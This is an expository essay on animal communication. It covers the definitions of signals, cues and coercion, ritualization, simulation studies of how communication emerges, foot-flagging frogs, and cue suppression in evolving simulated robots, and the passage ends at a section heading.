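# Cues and signals: the value of information that senders cannot shape

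## What signals, cues and coercion are

In animal communication, a signal is an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on a receiver, the animal that responds to it. A cue also informs a receiver but did not evolve to do so. Carbon dioxide is a cue for mosquitoes. Vertebrates breathe it out because their metabolism produces it, and a cow gains nothing when a mosquito detects its breath. *Impact of elevated CO2 background levels*, a study of how mosquitoes look for hosts, counts carbon dioxide among the most important smells that lead them to one. A firefly's flash is a signal, because the organs that produce it evolved for the light's effect on other fireflies. Stegmann (2013), in the *Introduction* to a collection on animal communication theory, describes how males fly about on summer evenings emitting pulses of light from these specialised organs, and females answer with pulses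 of their own until the male finds the female.

The difference matters to a receiver because selection on the flash favours senders (the parties whose traits carry the information) that get a response they benefit from, whether or not the receiver ends up well informed. Selection has not shaped the cow's breath in this way. How useful this independence from the sender's interests is to a receiver, and how easily it disappears, depends first on what separates signals from cues.

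### Three clauses and what each excludes

In their 2003 book *Animal Signals*, the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that (1) changes how other organisms behave, (2) evolved because of that effect, and (3) works because the receiver's response also evolved. Later authors often return to this definition.

The first clause leaves out anything that no other organism reacts to, such as the colour of a healthy animal's liver. The second leaves out cues. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the example of a predator's height. Other animals may flee from a tall predator because height goes with danger, but predators' height did not evolve to alarm them. The third clause leaves out coercion, for which Smit's example is a push. A push moves another animal and may well have evolved because it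 does, so it meets the first two clauses. It fails the third because the pushed animal moves from the force of the push, not from an evolved response to it.

The definition also covers plants. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* applies the same three tests to flower colour and scent and finds that they generally pass. Colour and scent make the flower conspicuous, they evolved in many species because pollinators notice conspicuous flowers, and they work because pollinators search by colour and smell. The plant and the pollinator usually both gain, except when the plant advertises but offers no reward.

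One act can carry both a signal and a cue. A rattlesnake's rattle probably evolved to warn off predators, but in Pacific rattlesnakes the click rate also rises with the snake's body temperature, and the dominant frequency varies with its size. Stegmann describes an experiment in which Swaisgood, Rowe and Owings played recorded rattles to California ground squirrels and counted how often the squirrels flagged their tails. The squirrels flagged more at rattles than at plain tones, and more at the rattles of warm snakes than at those of cold ones. Warm snakes are more agile and so more dangerous. The rattle is a signal that a venomous snake is there, but its click rate is only a cue to how fast the snake can strike, because it did not evolve to convey that. So we have to apply the definition to individual features rather than to a whole animal or display.

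### Two questions, four answers

Thom Scott-Phillips, who works on the evolution of communication, reworded the third clause in 2008 so that the response must have evolved to be affected by that particular act or structure. His wording turns the definition into two yes-or-no questions, which Smit sets out in a table with rows for signals, cues and coercion. The remaining combination, no to both, covers animals that merely get in each other's way.

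| | The response evolved to be affected by the act | The response did not evolve to be affected by the act |
|---|---|---|
| **The act evolved for its effect on the other** | Signal (a firefly's flash) | Coercion (a push) |
| **The act did not evolve for that effect** | Cue (exhaled carbon dioxide, a predator's height) | No interaction in the technical sense (one animal stumbles over another) |

Mimicry is harder to classify. Monarch butterflies are poisonous and have a wing pattern that birds learn or evolve to avoid, which makes the pattern a signal. The Viceroy butterfly has nearly the same pattern, and textbooks traditionally describe it as edible, though biologists now dispute this. In a 2015 discussion of Scott-Phillips's table, the anthropologist Dan Sperber asked whether the Viceroy is signalling too, since the bird's avoidance is certainly an evolved response. Scott-Phillips replied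 that the avoidance evolved in response to Monarchs, not Viceroys, so the Viceroy's pattern is coercion. In *Key notions in the study of communication*, Sperber (2015) prefers to call it manipulation, because the Viceroy exploits the bird's judgement and forces nothing. He sees a continuum from manipulation to honest signalling.

Sperber's second complaint was that the table fits any action that triggers a reaction. Elephants don't produce dung in order to affect dung beetles, but the beetles evolved to eat it, so strictly by the table the dung is a cue. Scott-Phillips saw no problem with this. Sperber replied that the beetle first recognises the dung by its perceptible properties and then eats it, and that only the first step involves a cue. This seems right. A plant that grows better in the same dung benefits without recognising it. The word "cue" is therefore best kept for features that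 a receiver uses to guide its behaviour.

A cue also differs from an index, which is a signal physically tied to the quality it shows. For example, the pitch of a frog's call depends on the mass of its vocal cords. A cue may be tied to a quality just as firmly, but unlike an index, it did not evolve to affect receivers.

### Eavesdropping

The same trait can fall into different cells of the table for different receivers, because the table classifies a relation between one sender and one receiver. Male túngara frogs court with a call made of a "whine" and sometimes one or more "chucks", and females prefer calls with chucks. So does the fringe-lipped bat, which finds the frogs by their calls and eats them. The call is a signal for the female, but the bat is an eavesdropper, a receiver that uses a signal shaped for someone else. Eavesdropping also happens within species. *Using the Senses in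 Animal Communication* (Cartmill, 2023) describes male chickadees that overhear a singing contest between two other males and afterwards defend their territory more aggressively against the winner.

The biologist Oren Hasson remarked in a letter to Maynard Smith that, for the receiver, eavesdropping is in many ways equivalent to reading cues from the environment. This is true of bats listening to frogs in the sense that no frog evolved its call to impress bats. But unlike the cow's breath, the call has been shaped by selection as a signal. If male frogs evolve to sound larger than they are, both females and bats hear the exaggeration. And once eavesdroppers respond regularly, a sender can use its signals to influence them. Hasson (2000), in *Debating about Animal Signals & Communication*, reports seeing bulbuls give a call that they normally direct at predators in order to distract an enemy.

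### Information or influence

Biologists have argued about these definitions for half a century. In 1995 the ethologist Marian Dawkins complained that the confusion had reached "monumental proportions". Some of the argument is about words, but part of it has consequences.

The older view defines signals by information. Daniel Otte wrote in 1974 that signals are characteristics "fashioned or maintained by natural selection because they convey information", and Billings and Blumstein (2019) find information, stated or implied, in many definitions of animal communication since. In one common sense of the word, a trait carries information if a receiver can use it to predict something. Stegmann illustrates this with red deer. Suppose a stag has no idea whether his rival is weak (W) or strong (S), so that each has a probability of 0.5. Strong males roar frequently (F) 80% of the time and weak males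 5% of the time. If the rival roars frequently, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that he is weak:

$$P(W|F) = \frac{P(W)\,P(F|W)}{P(W)\,P(F|W) + P(S)\,P(F|S)} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.06$$

One bout of roaring has taken the stag's estimate from 50% to 6%. The formula doesn't include the reason stags roar, so it would work equally well for footprints. This is the standard objection to defining communication by information alone. As Carazo and Font (2010) point out in *Putting information back into biological communication*, such a definition includes the noise that an owl's prey makes in the dark, which almost nobody wants to call a signal.

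Otte's definition avoids this by requiring that the trait evolved because it informs. But it has another problem, because informing others often does not benefit the sender. Laidre and Johnstone, in *Animal signals*, retell an argument of Maynard Smith's. Suppose a threat display reliably means that the animal will attack, so opponents back off. A mutant that gives the display with no intention of attacking wins resources without having to fight. Its descendants spread until every animal threatens and the display carries no information. Something other than the wish to inform must prevent this if signals are to stay informative.

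Richard Dawkins and John Krebs concluded in 1978 that signals evolve to manipulate receivers, by which they meant only that signals get receivers to do what benefits the sender, even if this harms the receivers. Some of the evidence for this view comes from relatives of the túngara frog. In one related species, males never produce chucks, yet females prefer their own species' call when experimenters add chucks to it. This suggests that the preference came first and males of other species evolved the sound to exploit it, although later work has challenged this history. Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010) went further and proposed a definition in which the central function of signalling is to influence receivers, not to transmit encoded information. Scott-Phillips's objection to information is more methodological. A call reduces an observer's uncertainty about countless things, including whether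 the caller is alive, and Scott-Phillips argued that the only objective way to pick out the relevant ones is to look at how receivers respond. Once the definition refers to those responses, the word "information" adds nothing to it.

Researchers disagree about how to read this camp's founding text. Laidre and Johnstone think Dawkins and Krebs wanted to abandon entirely the idea that signals carry information. Carazo and Font say the two were attacking only the belief that selection makes signals clearer for the receiver's benefit. Dawkins and Krebs revised their position in 1984, arguing that receivers evolve to be "mind-readers" that use regularities in a sender's behaviour to predict what it will do next.

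An account based only on effects cannot easily handle deception. A cockerel calls hens to food, and sometimes gives the same call when there is no food. The hens come running both times, and the cases differ only in whether there is food, as the call normally indicates. Carazo and Font therefore define "functional information" as whatever attribute of the sender or the surroundings correlates with the signal and explains why responding to it evolved. Deception is then a signal given without that attribute. They describe communication as a trade in which senders get effects and receivers get information.

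Font and Carazo (2010) add an argument about eavesdroppers in a companion article, *Animals in translation*. Everyone agrees that the bat extracts information from the frog's call, so it would be odd to deny that the female frog, for whom the call evolved, does the same. This is persuasive against anyone who wants to drop information from the subject altogether, but less so against Scott-Phillips, who could accept that receivers learn things and still leave the word out of the definition. Scarantino likewise holds that neither idea suffices alone, because signals spread by benefiting their producers, and they provide that benefit by carrying information to others.

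The Maynard Smith and Harper definition is compatible with either side, partly because it leaves much open. *John Maynard Smith's notion of animal signals* (2005) notes that Maynard Smith, like most ethologists, assumed signals have content, but that the definition does not specify what determines a given signal's content.

### Hasson's disagreement with Maynard Smith

In a letter written in July 2000, while Maynard Smith was working out his terminology, Hasson criticised an earlier version of the definition that had only the first two clauses. He objected that it counted pushing and shoving as signals, so they would have to be excluded separately. He proposed defining signals through the receiver's knowledge, by which he meant the values an individual assigns to everything that bears on its next decision, and its uncertainty about those values. Signals are then characters that evolve because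 they change that knowledge and so change behaviour. This excludes a push, which moves an animal without acting through its knowledge.

The 2003 book instead excludes the push through the third clause, about the evolved response. The two remedies classify at least two kinds of case differently. Hasson's version can count a signal that has no visible effect, such as a display that leaves a rival's estimate of the sender's strength unchanged but makes the rival surer of it. It also keeps cheats in the category, as Hasson (1997) intended, because a mimic changes what the receiver "knows" for the worse and evolved because of that effect. Under Scott-Phillips's reading of the third clause, the mimic is coercive. Hasson's version is harder to apply, because finding out what a receiver's estimates are is harder than watching whether it runs away.

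They also disagreed about what counts as an index. A cat that arches its back looks bigger. Every cat gains by doing this, so eventually all cats do it and the arched back becomes a fair guide to size. A bird that fans its tail makes the tail's condition easier to see without making it look any better, so birds with poor tails lose by fanning. Hasson kept the word "index" for the cat's display, called the bird's an amplifier, and complained that Maynard Smith had lumped the two together. The distinction is somewhat useful because it is harder to explain why a trait spreads when some of its bearers are worse off for having it.

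In his last letter to Hasson in their exchange (Hasson and Maynard Smith 2000), Maynard Smith wrote that he saw no disagreement about evolutionary mechanisms and that any remaining disagreement was about terminology. Hasson, in a later essay also titled *Animal Signals*, did not regard their differences as fundamental either.

Otte, Maynard Smith and Harper, Scott-Phillips and Hasson all distinguish cues from signals by asking what the trait evolved for. They disagree about where to draw the line between signals and coercion, and about what receivers get from a signal.

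### Learning, culture and Goffman's contrast

The definitions so far refer to evolution, by which most biologists mean genetic evolution. But learning and imitation can also fit an act to its effect on others, because individuals repeat behaviour that works and people copy successful habits from one another. Someone who wears a band's T-shirt in the hope of meeting other fans is signalling in this wider sense. Scott-Phillips's table allows for this because its criterion is whether an action is "designed" for its role, whatever process designed it.

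The extension matters because learning can shape a behaviour within hours, while selection would need many generations. Hasson recalls a story from Jane Goodall's *In the Shadow of Man* about a young chimpanzee who noticed a banana that the others had missed. He walked off purposefully into the forest, the others followed, and later he came back alone and took it. Walking off like that is normally a cue that an animal is ready to move on, but Hasson says this chimpanzee faked a cue. Whether a behaviour is a cue can depend on the occasion, and an observer who knows only the species' evolutionary history may get it wrong.

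In 1959, the sociologist Erving Goffman drew a similar distinction for people, which Cartmill compares with the biologists' one. A person *gives* an expression by purposely using words and other symbols with agreed meanings, and *gives off* an expression through actions that may be unconscious and from which others draw conclusions. Cartmill illustrates the same contrast with birds. A pigeon with an injured leg limps, and predators can infer that it is weak, while some other birds perform a broken-wing display that evolved to lead predators away from the nest. Locke (2021), in *The Indexical Voice*, likewise separates the signals that humans and other primates send from the cues they emit.

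The two contrasts classify some traits differently, because Goffman's depends on purpose and the biological one on history. Nobody blushes on purpose, so in Goffman's terms a blush is something a person gives off. Yet Smit cites blushing as a bodily reaction that acquired a signalling function through ritualization, the process by which selection turns a cue into a signal. If that is right, a blush is also a signal in the biological sense. The fact that a sender cannot control a trait, or is not even aware of it, is therefore poor evidence that nothing has shaped the trait for an audience.

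### Unshaped does not mean accurate

Cues can mislead, since the definition of a cue does not require it to be honest evidence. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Summary* of a textbook on animal communication explains that animals monitor cues because they cannot directly measure the conditions they care about, and that cues are typically imperfect guides because they are only correlated with those conditions.

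The stag's calculation shows how much the two properties can differ. Accuracy depends on how differently strong and weak males behave, and for roaring the figures were 80% and 5%. If 55% of strong males and 45% of weak ones had a feature that their ancestors were never selected to display, a rival who saw it should lower his estimate that the other is weak from 50% to 45%, a change hardly worth looking for. Roaring is a signal, and it is far more informative. Laidre and Johnstone expect signals in general to be honest on average, because receivers would otherwise stop attending to them.

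Cues can be very accurate when they are closely tied by physical processes to what they reveal. *Emotional expression in human odour* suggests that the smell of fear may be such a cue. If microbes produce the smell from the breakdown products of stress hormones, which is still a hypothesis, this chemistry would make it accurate. A person could hardly produce the smell without the stress, and its strength would follow the strength of the fear. Cues can also get worse without any change in the sender. When the background level of carbon dioxide rises, it masks the plume from a host and interferes with the mosquito's take-off, even though the cow is breathing as before.

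Whether senders have shaped the information affects the direction of receivers' errors. Moulting mantis shrimps cannot back up a threat, yet they threaten often and opponents flee, a mistake that benefits the shrimp making the display. A hawk also makes a mistake if it takes a pigeon's limp for illness when the bird only has a thorn in its foot, but pigeons were not selected to cause that mistake. A cue's errors may be large, and may even all lean the same way, but not because the sender profits from them.

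## How a cue becomes a signal

Many animal signals began as cues, partly because a signal is hard to start from nothing. Calling doesn't benefit an animal until others respond, and a tendency to respond doesn't benefit those others until some animal calls. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues (2012), in *How do communication systems emerge?*, describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem.

*Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) models alarm and food calls with a signalling game that illustrates why signalling can be hard to start. One animal has found food and can call at a cost $C_S$. Another can come over at a cost $C_R$. If it does, the caller gains $P_S$ and the newcomer gains $P_R$. If both gains are 5 and both costs are 1, each animal nets 4 where calling and responding are established. Where nobody calls or responds, the first mutant that calls gets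 −1, so selection removes it. The first mutant that would respond to a call gets 0 because it never hears one, so selection doesn't favour it.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues showed with a mathematical model that a population without communication is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare mutants who behave differently do not spread. Communication can therefore fail to appear even when both parties would gain from it.

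A signalling system can start if half of it, the sound or the response to it, already exists for some other reason. In ritualization, the sound exists first, as a cue. If animals that find food make a noise as they eat, the first animal to approach the noise gains 4 immediately. Once others do the same, selection can start to act on the noise. In sensory manipulation, the response exists first. If animals already approach a certain sound because their prey makes it, the first animal to imitate that sound over its food also gains 4. In the previous section's two-question table, ritualization starts from the cue cell and sensory manipulation from the coercion cell.

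Marking a territory with urine is a classic case of ritualization, cited in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* (Blythe and Scott-Phillips, 2014). Animals used to leave their territory to urinate, so the smell roughly showed where the territory ended. Neighbours could use it before any animal urinated to inform them.

### Mind-reading and manipulation

Krebs and Dawkins (1984) describe ritualization as a contest between mind-reading by receivers and manipulation by senders, who turn that mind-reading to their own advantage. They thought mind-reading commonly comes first, because an animal tuned to another's behaviour gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system".

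An example with two dogs, which Noble also uses, illustrates their argument. A dog that is about to bite draws back its lips to keep them out of the way of its teeth. The bared teeth are at first only a by-product of biting. Some opponents notice them and run away before the attack comes. These opponents suffer fewer injuries, so the habit of fleeing from bared teeth spreads, and the teeth become a cue. A dog can now win a bone without a fight by baring its teeth, so selection favours dogs that bare them sooner, for longer, or even when too weak to attack. The bared teeth have become a signal because dogs now bare them partly to make opponents flee.

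How much bluffing opponents will tolerate depends on how harmful a bite is compared with the value of the bone. Suppose a bite lowers an opponent's fitness by 10 units and the bone raises it by 2. Fleeing is then the better choice as long as the chance of a real attack is above 2/10, or one in five. If at first almost every dog with bared teeth attacks, bluffers can become very common before opponents would do better by ignoring bared teeth.

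Krebs and Dawkins expected receivers to become more sceptical in response and senders to become more extravagant, so that growls, bristling hair and stares would join the bared teeth. Where both sides gain from the response, as when a hunter recruits a partner to bring down large prey, they expected inconspicuous signals that take little effort, which they called "conspiratorial whispers". Noble's models supported only part of this. Signals did take less effort as the parties' interests converged, but signalling evolved only where both gained from it. In the simple game, arms races of increasingly extravagant signals never started.

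As long as no one reacts to the sight of a dog's teeth, selection does not act on how they look to others. It can do so once receivers respond, so a cue becomes more exposed to tampering as more receivers learn to use it. This is true however the contest between senders and receivers ends.

### Emancipation

Ritualization often changes the causes of a behaviour as well as its appearance. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen called this emancipation in a 1952 paper on signals derived from other activities. According to *Heads and Tails*, a study of visual signals in cats, Tinbergen identified several processes that biologists now group under ritualization, including emancipation from the original function and stereotypy, a reduction in how much the behaviour varies. In *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays*, Schwark, Fuxjager and Schmidt (2022) describe emancipation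 as a process in which the behaviour becomes independent of its original triggers and new factors, such as a social or sexual encounter, set it off instead. They name locomotion and breathing as typical starting points, and stress that selection has to work on existing neural programs.

Urine marking shows the change. A full bladder was the original trigger, but a dog that lifts its leg at every lamp post when its bladder is almost empty is responding to the lamp post and the smell of other dogs. Macmillan's biology textbook uses scent marking as its example of ritualization and lists three changes, which are greater separation from the original function, greater conspicuousness and less variation.

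For a receiver, emancipation is probably the most important of these. A full bladder or an imminent bite produced the original cue whether or not anybody was paying attention, and that causal link made the cue worth reading. Emancipation weakens or breaks the link. Bared teeth may still predict attacks afterwards, but something else must then keep them accurate, such as the risk that an opponent will stand its ground.

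Stereotypy has a disadvantage for receivers too, though a smaller one. The zoologist Desmond Morris, whom *Studies of the Behavioral Sequences* quotes at length, argued that a variable reaction has to become constant in form when it turns into a signal. He thought the conflict between variability and constancy often ends in a compromise, which he called "typical intensity". A constant form is easier to recognise at a glance, but the lost variation may have been informative. If dogs once opened their mouths wider the closer they were to biting, receivers that see a display with one standard width can recognise the threat but can't judge from the width how serious it is.

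Maynard Smith and Harper suggested that stereotypy evolves because it standardises competition, which makes rivals easier to compare. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* objects that instincts with no signalling function are often stereotyped too. If so, a rigid, repetitive form is weak evidence that a behaviour is a signal, and biologists have to look at what triggers it and who responds.

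Morris also noted that the same change can happen within one animal's lifetime, and called this stylization. The argument about the dogs also applies to learned behaviour.

### When the response comes first

Sensory manipulation works the other way round, starting with a response the receiver already has. In many insects the male offers the female a gift of food before mating. Blythe and Scott-Phillips explain that the females often already had a mechanism that prioritised feeding on large prey, so a male that presented food got a chance to mate. The female frogs mentioned earlier, which are attracted to added chucks although males of their species don't make them, may have a similar pre-existing preference.

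In ritualization, the receiver has information from the start, since it would not have evolved to use the cue unless the cue predicted something. In sensory manipulation, the sender's act need not predict anything at first. The female insect responds to the gift because food is worth having, and any information the gift gives about the male has to develop later.

Ritualization appears to be more common in nature than sensory manipulation. Scott-Phillips and colleagues offered an explanation in 2012 with a model in which sensory manipulation requires stricter conditions. Blythe and Scott-Phillips later argued that an action that existed before anybody responded to it must benefit the actor in some other way, or it would not exist. This benefit maintains the action while a response evolves. They see no equivalent guarantee that the reactor benefits from a pre-existing reaction.

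A reaction such as chasing large prey surely evolved because the receiver benefited from catching the prey. When a sender triggers the reaction with something else, the receiver may gain nothing or be harmed, and selection may then weaken the reaction before a signal is established.

### Lights on a grid

Blythe and Scott-Phillips tested both routes in their 2014 simulation. Most earlier simulations had made some agents senders and others receivers from the outset, so they could only show how existing communication changes. Blythe and Scott-Phillips instead put agents on a square grid with food at random locations and gave each agent a light. Nothing in the program made the light a signal. Each agent inherited four numbers, any of which could mutate, and agents that ate more left more offspring.

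| Parameter | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, *b* | 0 to 1 | How readily the agent uses its light |
| Contrast, *c* | −1 to 1 | How closely the light depends on food (positive: on where there is food; negative: on where there is none) |
| Mobility, *m* | 0 to 1 | The probability of moving to a neighbouring square |
| Directionality, *d* | −1 to 1 | How consistently the agent moves towards the nearest light (positive) or away from it (negative) |

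The strength of the action is $A = bc$ and the strength of the reaction is $R = md$. When both are close to 1, agents light up on food and others come to the light, which is communication. Each agent could see only the lights of agents with the same values of $b$, $c$, $m$ and $d$. This removed any advantage in misleading others, so that how communication starts could be studied separately from what keeps it honest.

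They ran each condition 500 times, for 1,000 generations a run. When all four parameters began at zero, communication never emerged. None of the values ever rose above 0.1, although every agent would have done better with communication. This matches the stable silence of the 2012 model.

Two further conditions each started with half of the communication system in place. In the first, agents already lit up when on food ($b = c = 1$) but did not move ($m = 0$). In the second, agents already headed for lights ($m = d = 1$) but never switched one on ($b = 0$). Communication was more likely to emerge in the first condition, where the action preceded the response, as in ritualization.

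Part of the difference came from unreliable lights. As long as nobody uses a light, a mutation in *c* has no effect, so the connection between light and food can decay. When *c* was fixed at 1, so that a light could only mean food, populations that began with the reaction did much better (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁹). The corresponding restriction on populations that began with the action, which stopped agents from ignoring lights when they moved, made no detectable difference (p = 0.175).

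But populations that began with the action still did better under these restrictions. The authors argue that moving about helps an agent find food whether or not anyone communicates, so selection favours it in populations that begin with only the action. Populations that begin with the reaction must instead evolve the use of the light, which achieves nothing unless others respond. To test this, they gave agents that readily used their lights the same food advantage that wandering would have earned them. The gap between the two conditions was then no longer statistically significant, though it was fairly close to significance in the version with restrictions (p = 0.077).

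The advantage of starting with a cue therefore depends on which half of the system is useful on its own. The authors see no reason why a pre-existing action could not sometimes have the same advantage that movement had here.

Both half-built starting points in the simulation were one mutation away from communication. For example, an agent that already lit up on food, and would head for lights if it moved, only had to start moving. The experiment therefore compares the last step of each route and doesn't show how a population gets that far. It is also a little odd that mobility did not rise from the blank start if moving is a net benefit.

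In experiments with an equivalent task, pairs of participants with no agreed signals managed to invent some, which the simulated agents could not do. According to an article in The Psychologist, many participants found a way to show that they were trying to communicate, and their final systems bore traces of how they had done this. Attempts often failed when participants had no expectations about how the other person might behave. Scott-Phillips and colleagues count such invention as another route to communication, probably limited to humans. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (2025) describes a more recent model, in which communication emerges from differences in how the members of a large population behave. This is closer to ritualization than to the human experiments, because the communication develops from behaviour that originally was not communicative.

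### Arrival times that became signals

The agents on the grid had only one channel, a light. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023), simulated agents had a dedicated channel for signals but evolved to use a cue instead.

The agents lived on a circle with a nest and five foraging sites, one of which held food. A sender could detect the food on reaching that site, but a receiver could not. When both were in the nest, the receiver could perceive a signal from the sender. The sender could set the signal's strength (amplitude) to any value between 0 and 1, so the obvious solution was to use a different strength for each site. Each agent was controlled by a small neural network that began with random connections. A pair's score was the share of the last 20 of 100 time steps that the receiver spent at the food, averaged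 over five trials with the food at a different site each time. Forty separate populations, each with 1,000 pairs, evolved for 25,000 generations.

For comparison, they also evolved populations in which the receiver could not perceive signals. These populations never scored above about 0.2. Two thirds of their receivers went to the same site every time and were right once in five trials, while the rest drifted slowly through all five sites. When receivers could perceive signals, the average score rose to 0.472.

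Yet signal strength hardly varied with the location of the food. Forcing evolved senders to transmit at a strength that did not depend on the food's location left the score practically the same, at 0.471. The receivers were using the signal's timing. A sender that found food close to the nest came back sooner and stayed longer, so the signal's start and duration depended on where the food was. Shifting the start lowered performance in 38 of the 40 populations, and constraining the duration lowered it in 21. Twenty populations relied on both start and duration.

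Receivers began responding to the senders' timing very quickly. On average, a population's score exceeded the maximum possible without communication only 1.4 generations after the senders' timing began to vary with the location of the food. The generations in which these two changes occurred were closely correlated across populations (r = 0.90).

In a further experiment, senders were made to move at a fixed speed in one direction, which removed the cue because their arrival time could no longer vary with the food. All 40 populations evolved to use signal strength, and they ended with a higher score, 0.510 against 0.472. The better system could therefore evolve, but it took far longer to appear. Populations that could use timing passed the 0.2 mark 42 times faster. Without timing, the average score stayed at 0.2 for almost 800 generations, and individual populations took from 20 to 5,000 generations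 to pass it. The same chicken-and-egg problem caused the delay, because senders whose signal strength varied with the food had to arise by chance before receivers could evolve to use it.

None of the populations that began with timing ever switched to signal strength. Bernard and colleagues think this is because a change by either party would at first have disrupted the system they already had. A cue gets communication started quickly but may also commit both parties to a poorer version of it.

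The paper describes this as ritualization, in which selection turned arrival time from a cue into a signal. This is a fair account of the outcome, but the cue stage was unusual. Real foragers visit food because they need to eat, whereas these senders gained nothing from the food because only the receiver's position counted towards the score. Selection could therefore shape their trips only through the receiver's response, and timing seems to have been merely a cue for a generation or two.

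The shared score also gave sender and receiver the same interests, so a sender that returned at a misleading time would only have lowered its own chances of reproducing. The experiment is good evidence that receivers find an existing cue much more easily than they develop a code from nothing, and that selection on senders can then build on that cue. It can't show whether the arrival time would have stayed accurate if senders had benefited from keeping the food to themselves.

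### Frogs that wave their feet

Biologists studying real animals usually see only the end of this process and have to infer how it began. Foot-flagging frogs are useful here because two species look like an early and a late stage of it. A male Bornean rock frog, *Staurois parvus*, flags mainly at rivals. He raises a hind leg, swings it outward and back in an arc, and spreads his toes to show white webbing. *Multimodal Communication in a Noisy Environment* reports that a flag lasts 1.5 seconds on average. The small torrent frog of southern India, *Micrixalus saxicola*, also flags, but its feet are about as dark as its body, and males kick each other off rocks.

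Preininger, Boeckle and colleagues (2013), in *Divergent Receiver Responses to Components of Multimodal Signals*, suggest that flagging evolved from such kicks. A frog has to lift its leg before it can kick, so a rival that backed off at the sight of a raised leg would have avoided a fall into the stream. Selection could then have favoured a higher, slower lift and a brighter foot, until the frog no longer needed to kick. On this account, the Indian species is early in this process and the Bornean one, which the authors never saw kicking, is much further along.

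A field experiment compared the two species using a model frog with a loudspeaker and an extendable leg. The 31 Bornean males responded with 83 foot flags, 21 calls and 19 taps, in which a frog lifts its foot without stretching the leg. The 16 Indian males responded with 125 calls, 34 taps and no foot flags. The webbing of the Bornean frogs also contrasted 13 times more strongly with their surroundings. Both results fit the hypothesis, since ritualized displays should be more conspicuous and more freely used than the movements they came from.

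But these species belong to different families and evolved flagging separately, so the Indian frog isn't an ancestor of the Bornean one, or even a good stand-in for it. The experiment also didn't show that a bright foot matters to receivers. Frogs responded about equally to white and dark grey model feet, perhaps because both stood out sharply against the black loudspeaker behind them.

Limb displays could have originated without fighting. *Parasite defensive limb movements enhance acoustic signal attraction* concerns male little torrent frogs, whose limb movements range from trembling toes and wiping to full foot flags. If movements that fend off parasites also make a calling male more attractive, a display could have evolved from swatting insects.

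Preininger and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test must compare movements inherited from a common ancestor across related species, using their family tree. If flagging came from kicking, kicks should be older than flags on the branches where flags arose. Species that kick but do not flag would be especially useful to study because, if the idea is right, rivals in those species should already retreat from a raised leg. Flags in a lineage that never kicked would be evidence against the idea, at least for that lineage.

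This comparison can be made several times in frogs. Holtz, Racicot and colleagues (2023) report in *Genome assembly of the foot-flagging frog, Staurois parvus* that flagging evolved independently five times and occurs in roughly two dozen species. They also cite evidence that the hind-leg muscles of flagging frogs have far more receptors for male sex hormones than those of frogs that cannot flag, although expression of the receptor gene was low in their own samples. Such a difference would suggest that selection has altered the senders' bodies, but it would not show whether the original movement was a kick. Published observations of other species are a starting point for that question. *Comment on 'Parasite defensive limb movements enhance acoustic signal attraction'* lists limb signals across frog families, including kicks and leg stretches during aggressive encounters, but many of the entries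 are based only on observation, not on experiments that show how receivers respond.

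## How selection hides information that rivals use

Ritualization develops a cue because the sender gains when others respond to it, but often the sender loses. A gull that dives repeatedly at one spot reveals a shoal of fish, and the gulls that join it eat fish it could have had. If less conspicuous feeders get more food and so leave more offspring, the cue will fade over the generations. This selection for senders that reveal less information is called cue suppression. A feature that is a good cue today may therefore become a poor one after rivals have used it for many generations.

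Some animals also adjust what they hide from moment to moment. Eurasian jays store food and lose some of it to thieves. *Caching at a distance* reports that they preferred to store food in a distant place when another jay could see them, but not when they were alone. They did not move away to eat powdered food, which they couldn't store, so they were not simply avoiding company. It is less clear whether jays take account of what a rival can see and which food it wants. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* describes tests of this, in which the jays showed no significant preference for the tray out of the rival's view, though there were only seven of them. A jay that hides food only when it notices a rival still gives information to any rival it has not noticed.

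### Robots whose lights revealed the food

Biologists can rarely watch a cue fade over many generations, so Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) used simulated robots in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. Ten robots at a time foraged in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, so a robot had to drive right up to one to tell which it was. It gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost a point for each unit at the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away. Every robot had a ring of blue lights that the others could see.

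A small neural network controlled each robot, and the robot's genes set the strengths of the network's 33 connections. There were 100 groups of ten robots. After each generation, the program took the 200 robots with the highest scores, recombined and mutated their genes, and distributed the 1,000 offspring among new groups at random. Group members were therefore no more closely related to each other than to other robots, and a robot gained nothing by helping its group. Twenty separate populations, or selection lines, evolved this way for 500 generations.

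In one version of the experiment, the program switched each robot's light on at random half the time, so the robots could not use their lights to inform or mislead each other. But as they evolved to find the food and stay there, they crowded around it. After the second generation, blue light was always significantly brighter near the food than in the rest of the arena. After the ninth, robots tended to drive towards blue light. The light had become a cue to the food because the robots gathered there.

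In the other version, the genes also controlled when a robot lit up. To find out how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's field of view into four quadrants and ranked them by brightness at every time step until the robot reached the food. They then worked out how often the food lay in the brightest quadrant, the second brightest and so on. If these proportions are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the information index is

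$$I = \frac{H_{max} - H}{H_{max}}, \qquad H = -\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q$$

Here $H$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Its maximum, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, occurs when the food is equally likely to be in any quadrant. The index is 0 when brightness gives no information about the food's direction and 1 when it predicts the direction perfectly.

Where the light could evolve, the index rose quickly and peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. The index would have this value if, for example, the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. That is a useful clue, since a robot choosing at random would pick the right quadrant 25% of the time. The index then fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 22, it was always significantly lower than in the populations with random light.

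It fell because the robots lit up less, especially near the food. At first, they lit up about half the time everywhere. After generation 52, they were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison, and in nearly every generation they were also less likely to light up near the food than in the rest of the arena.

### Why the robots never went completely dark

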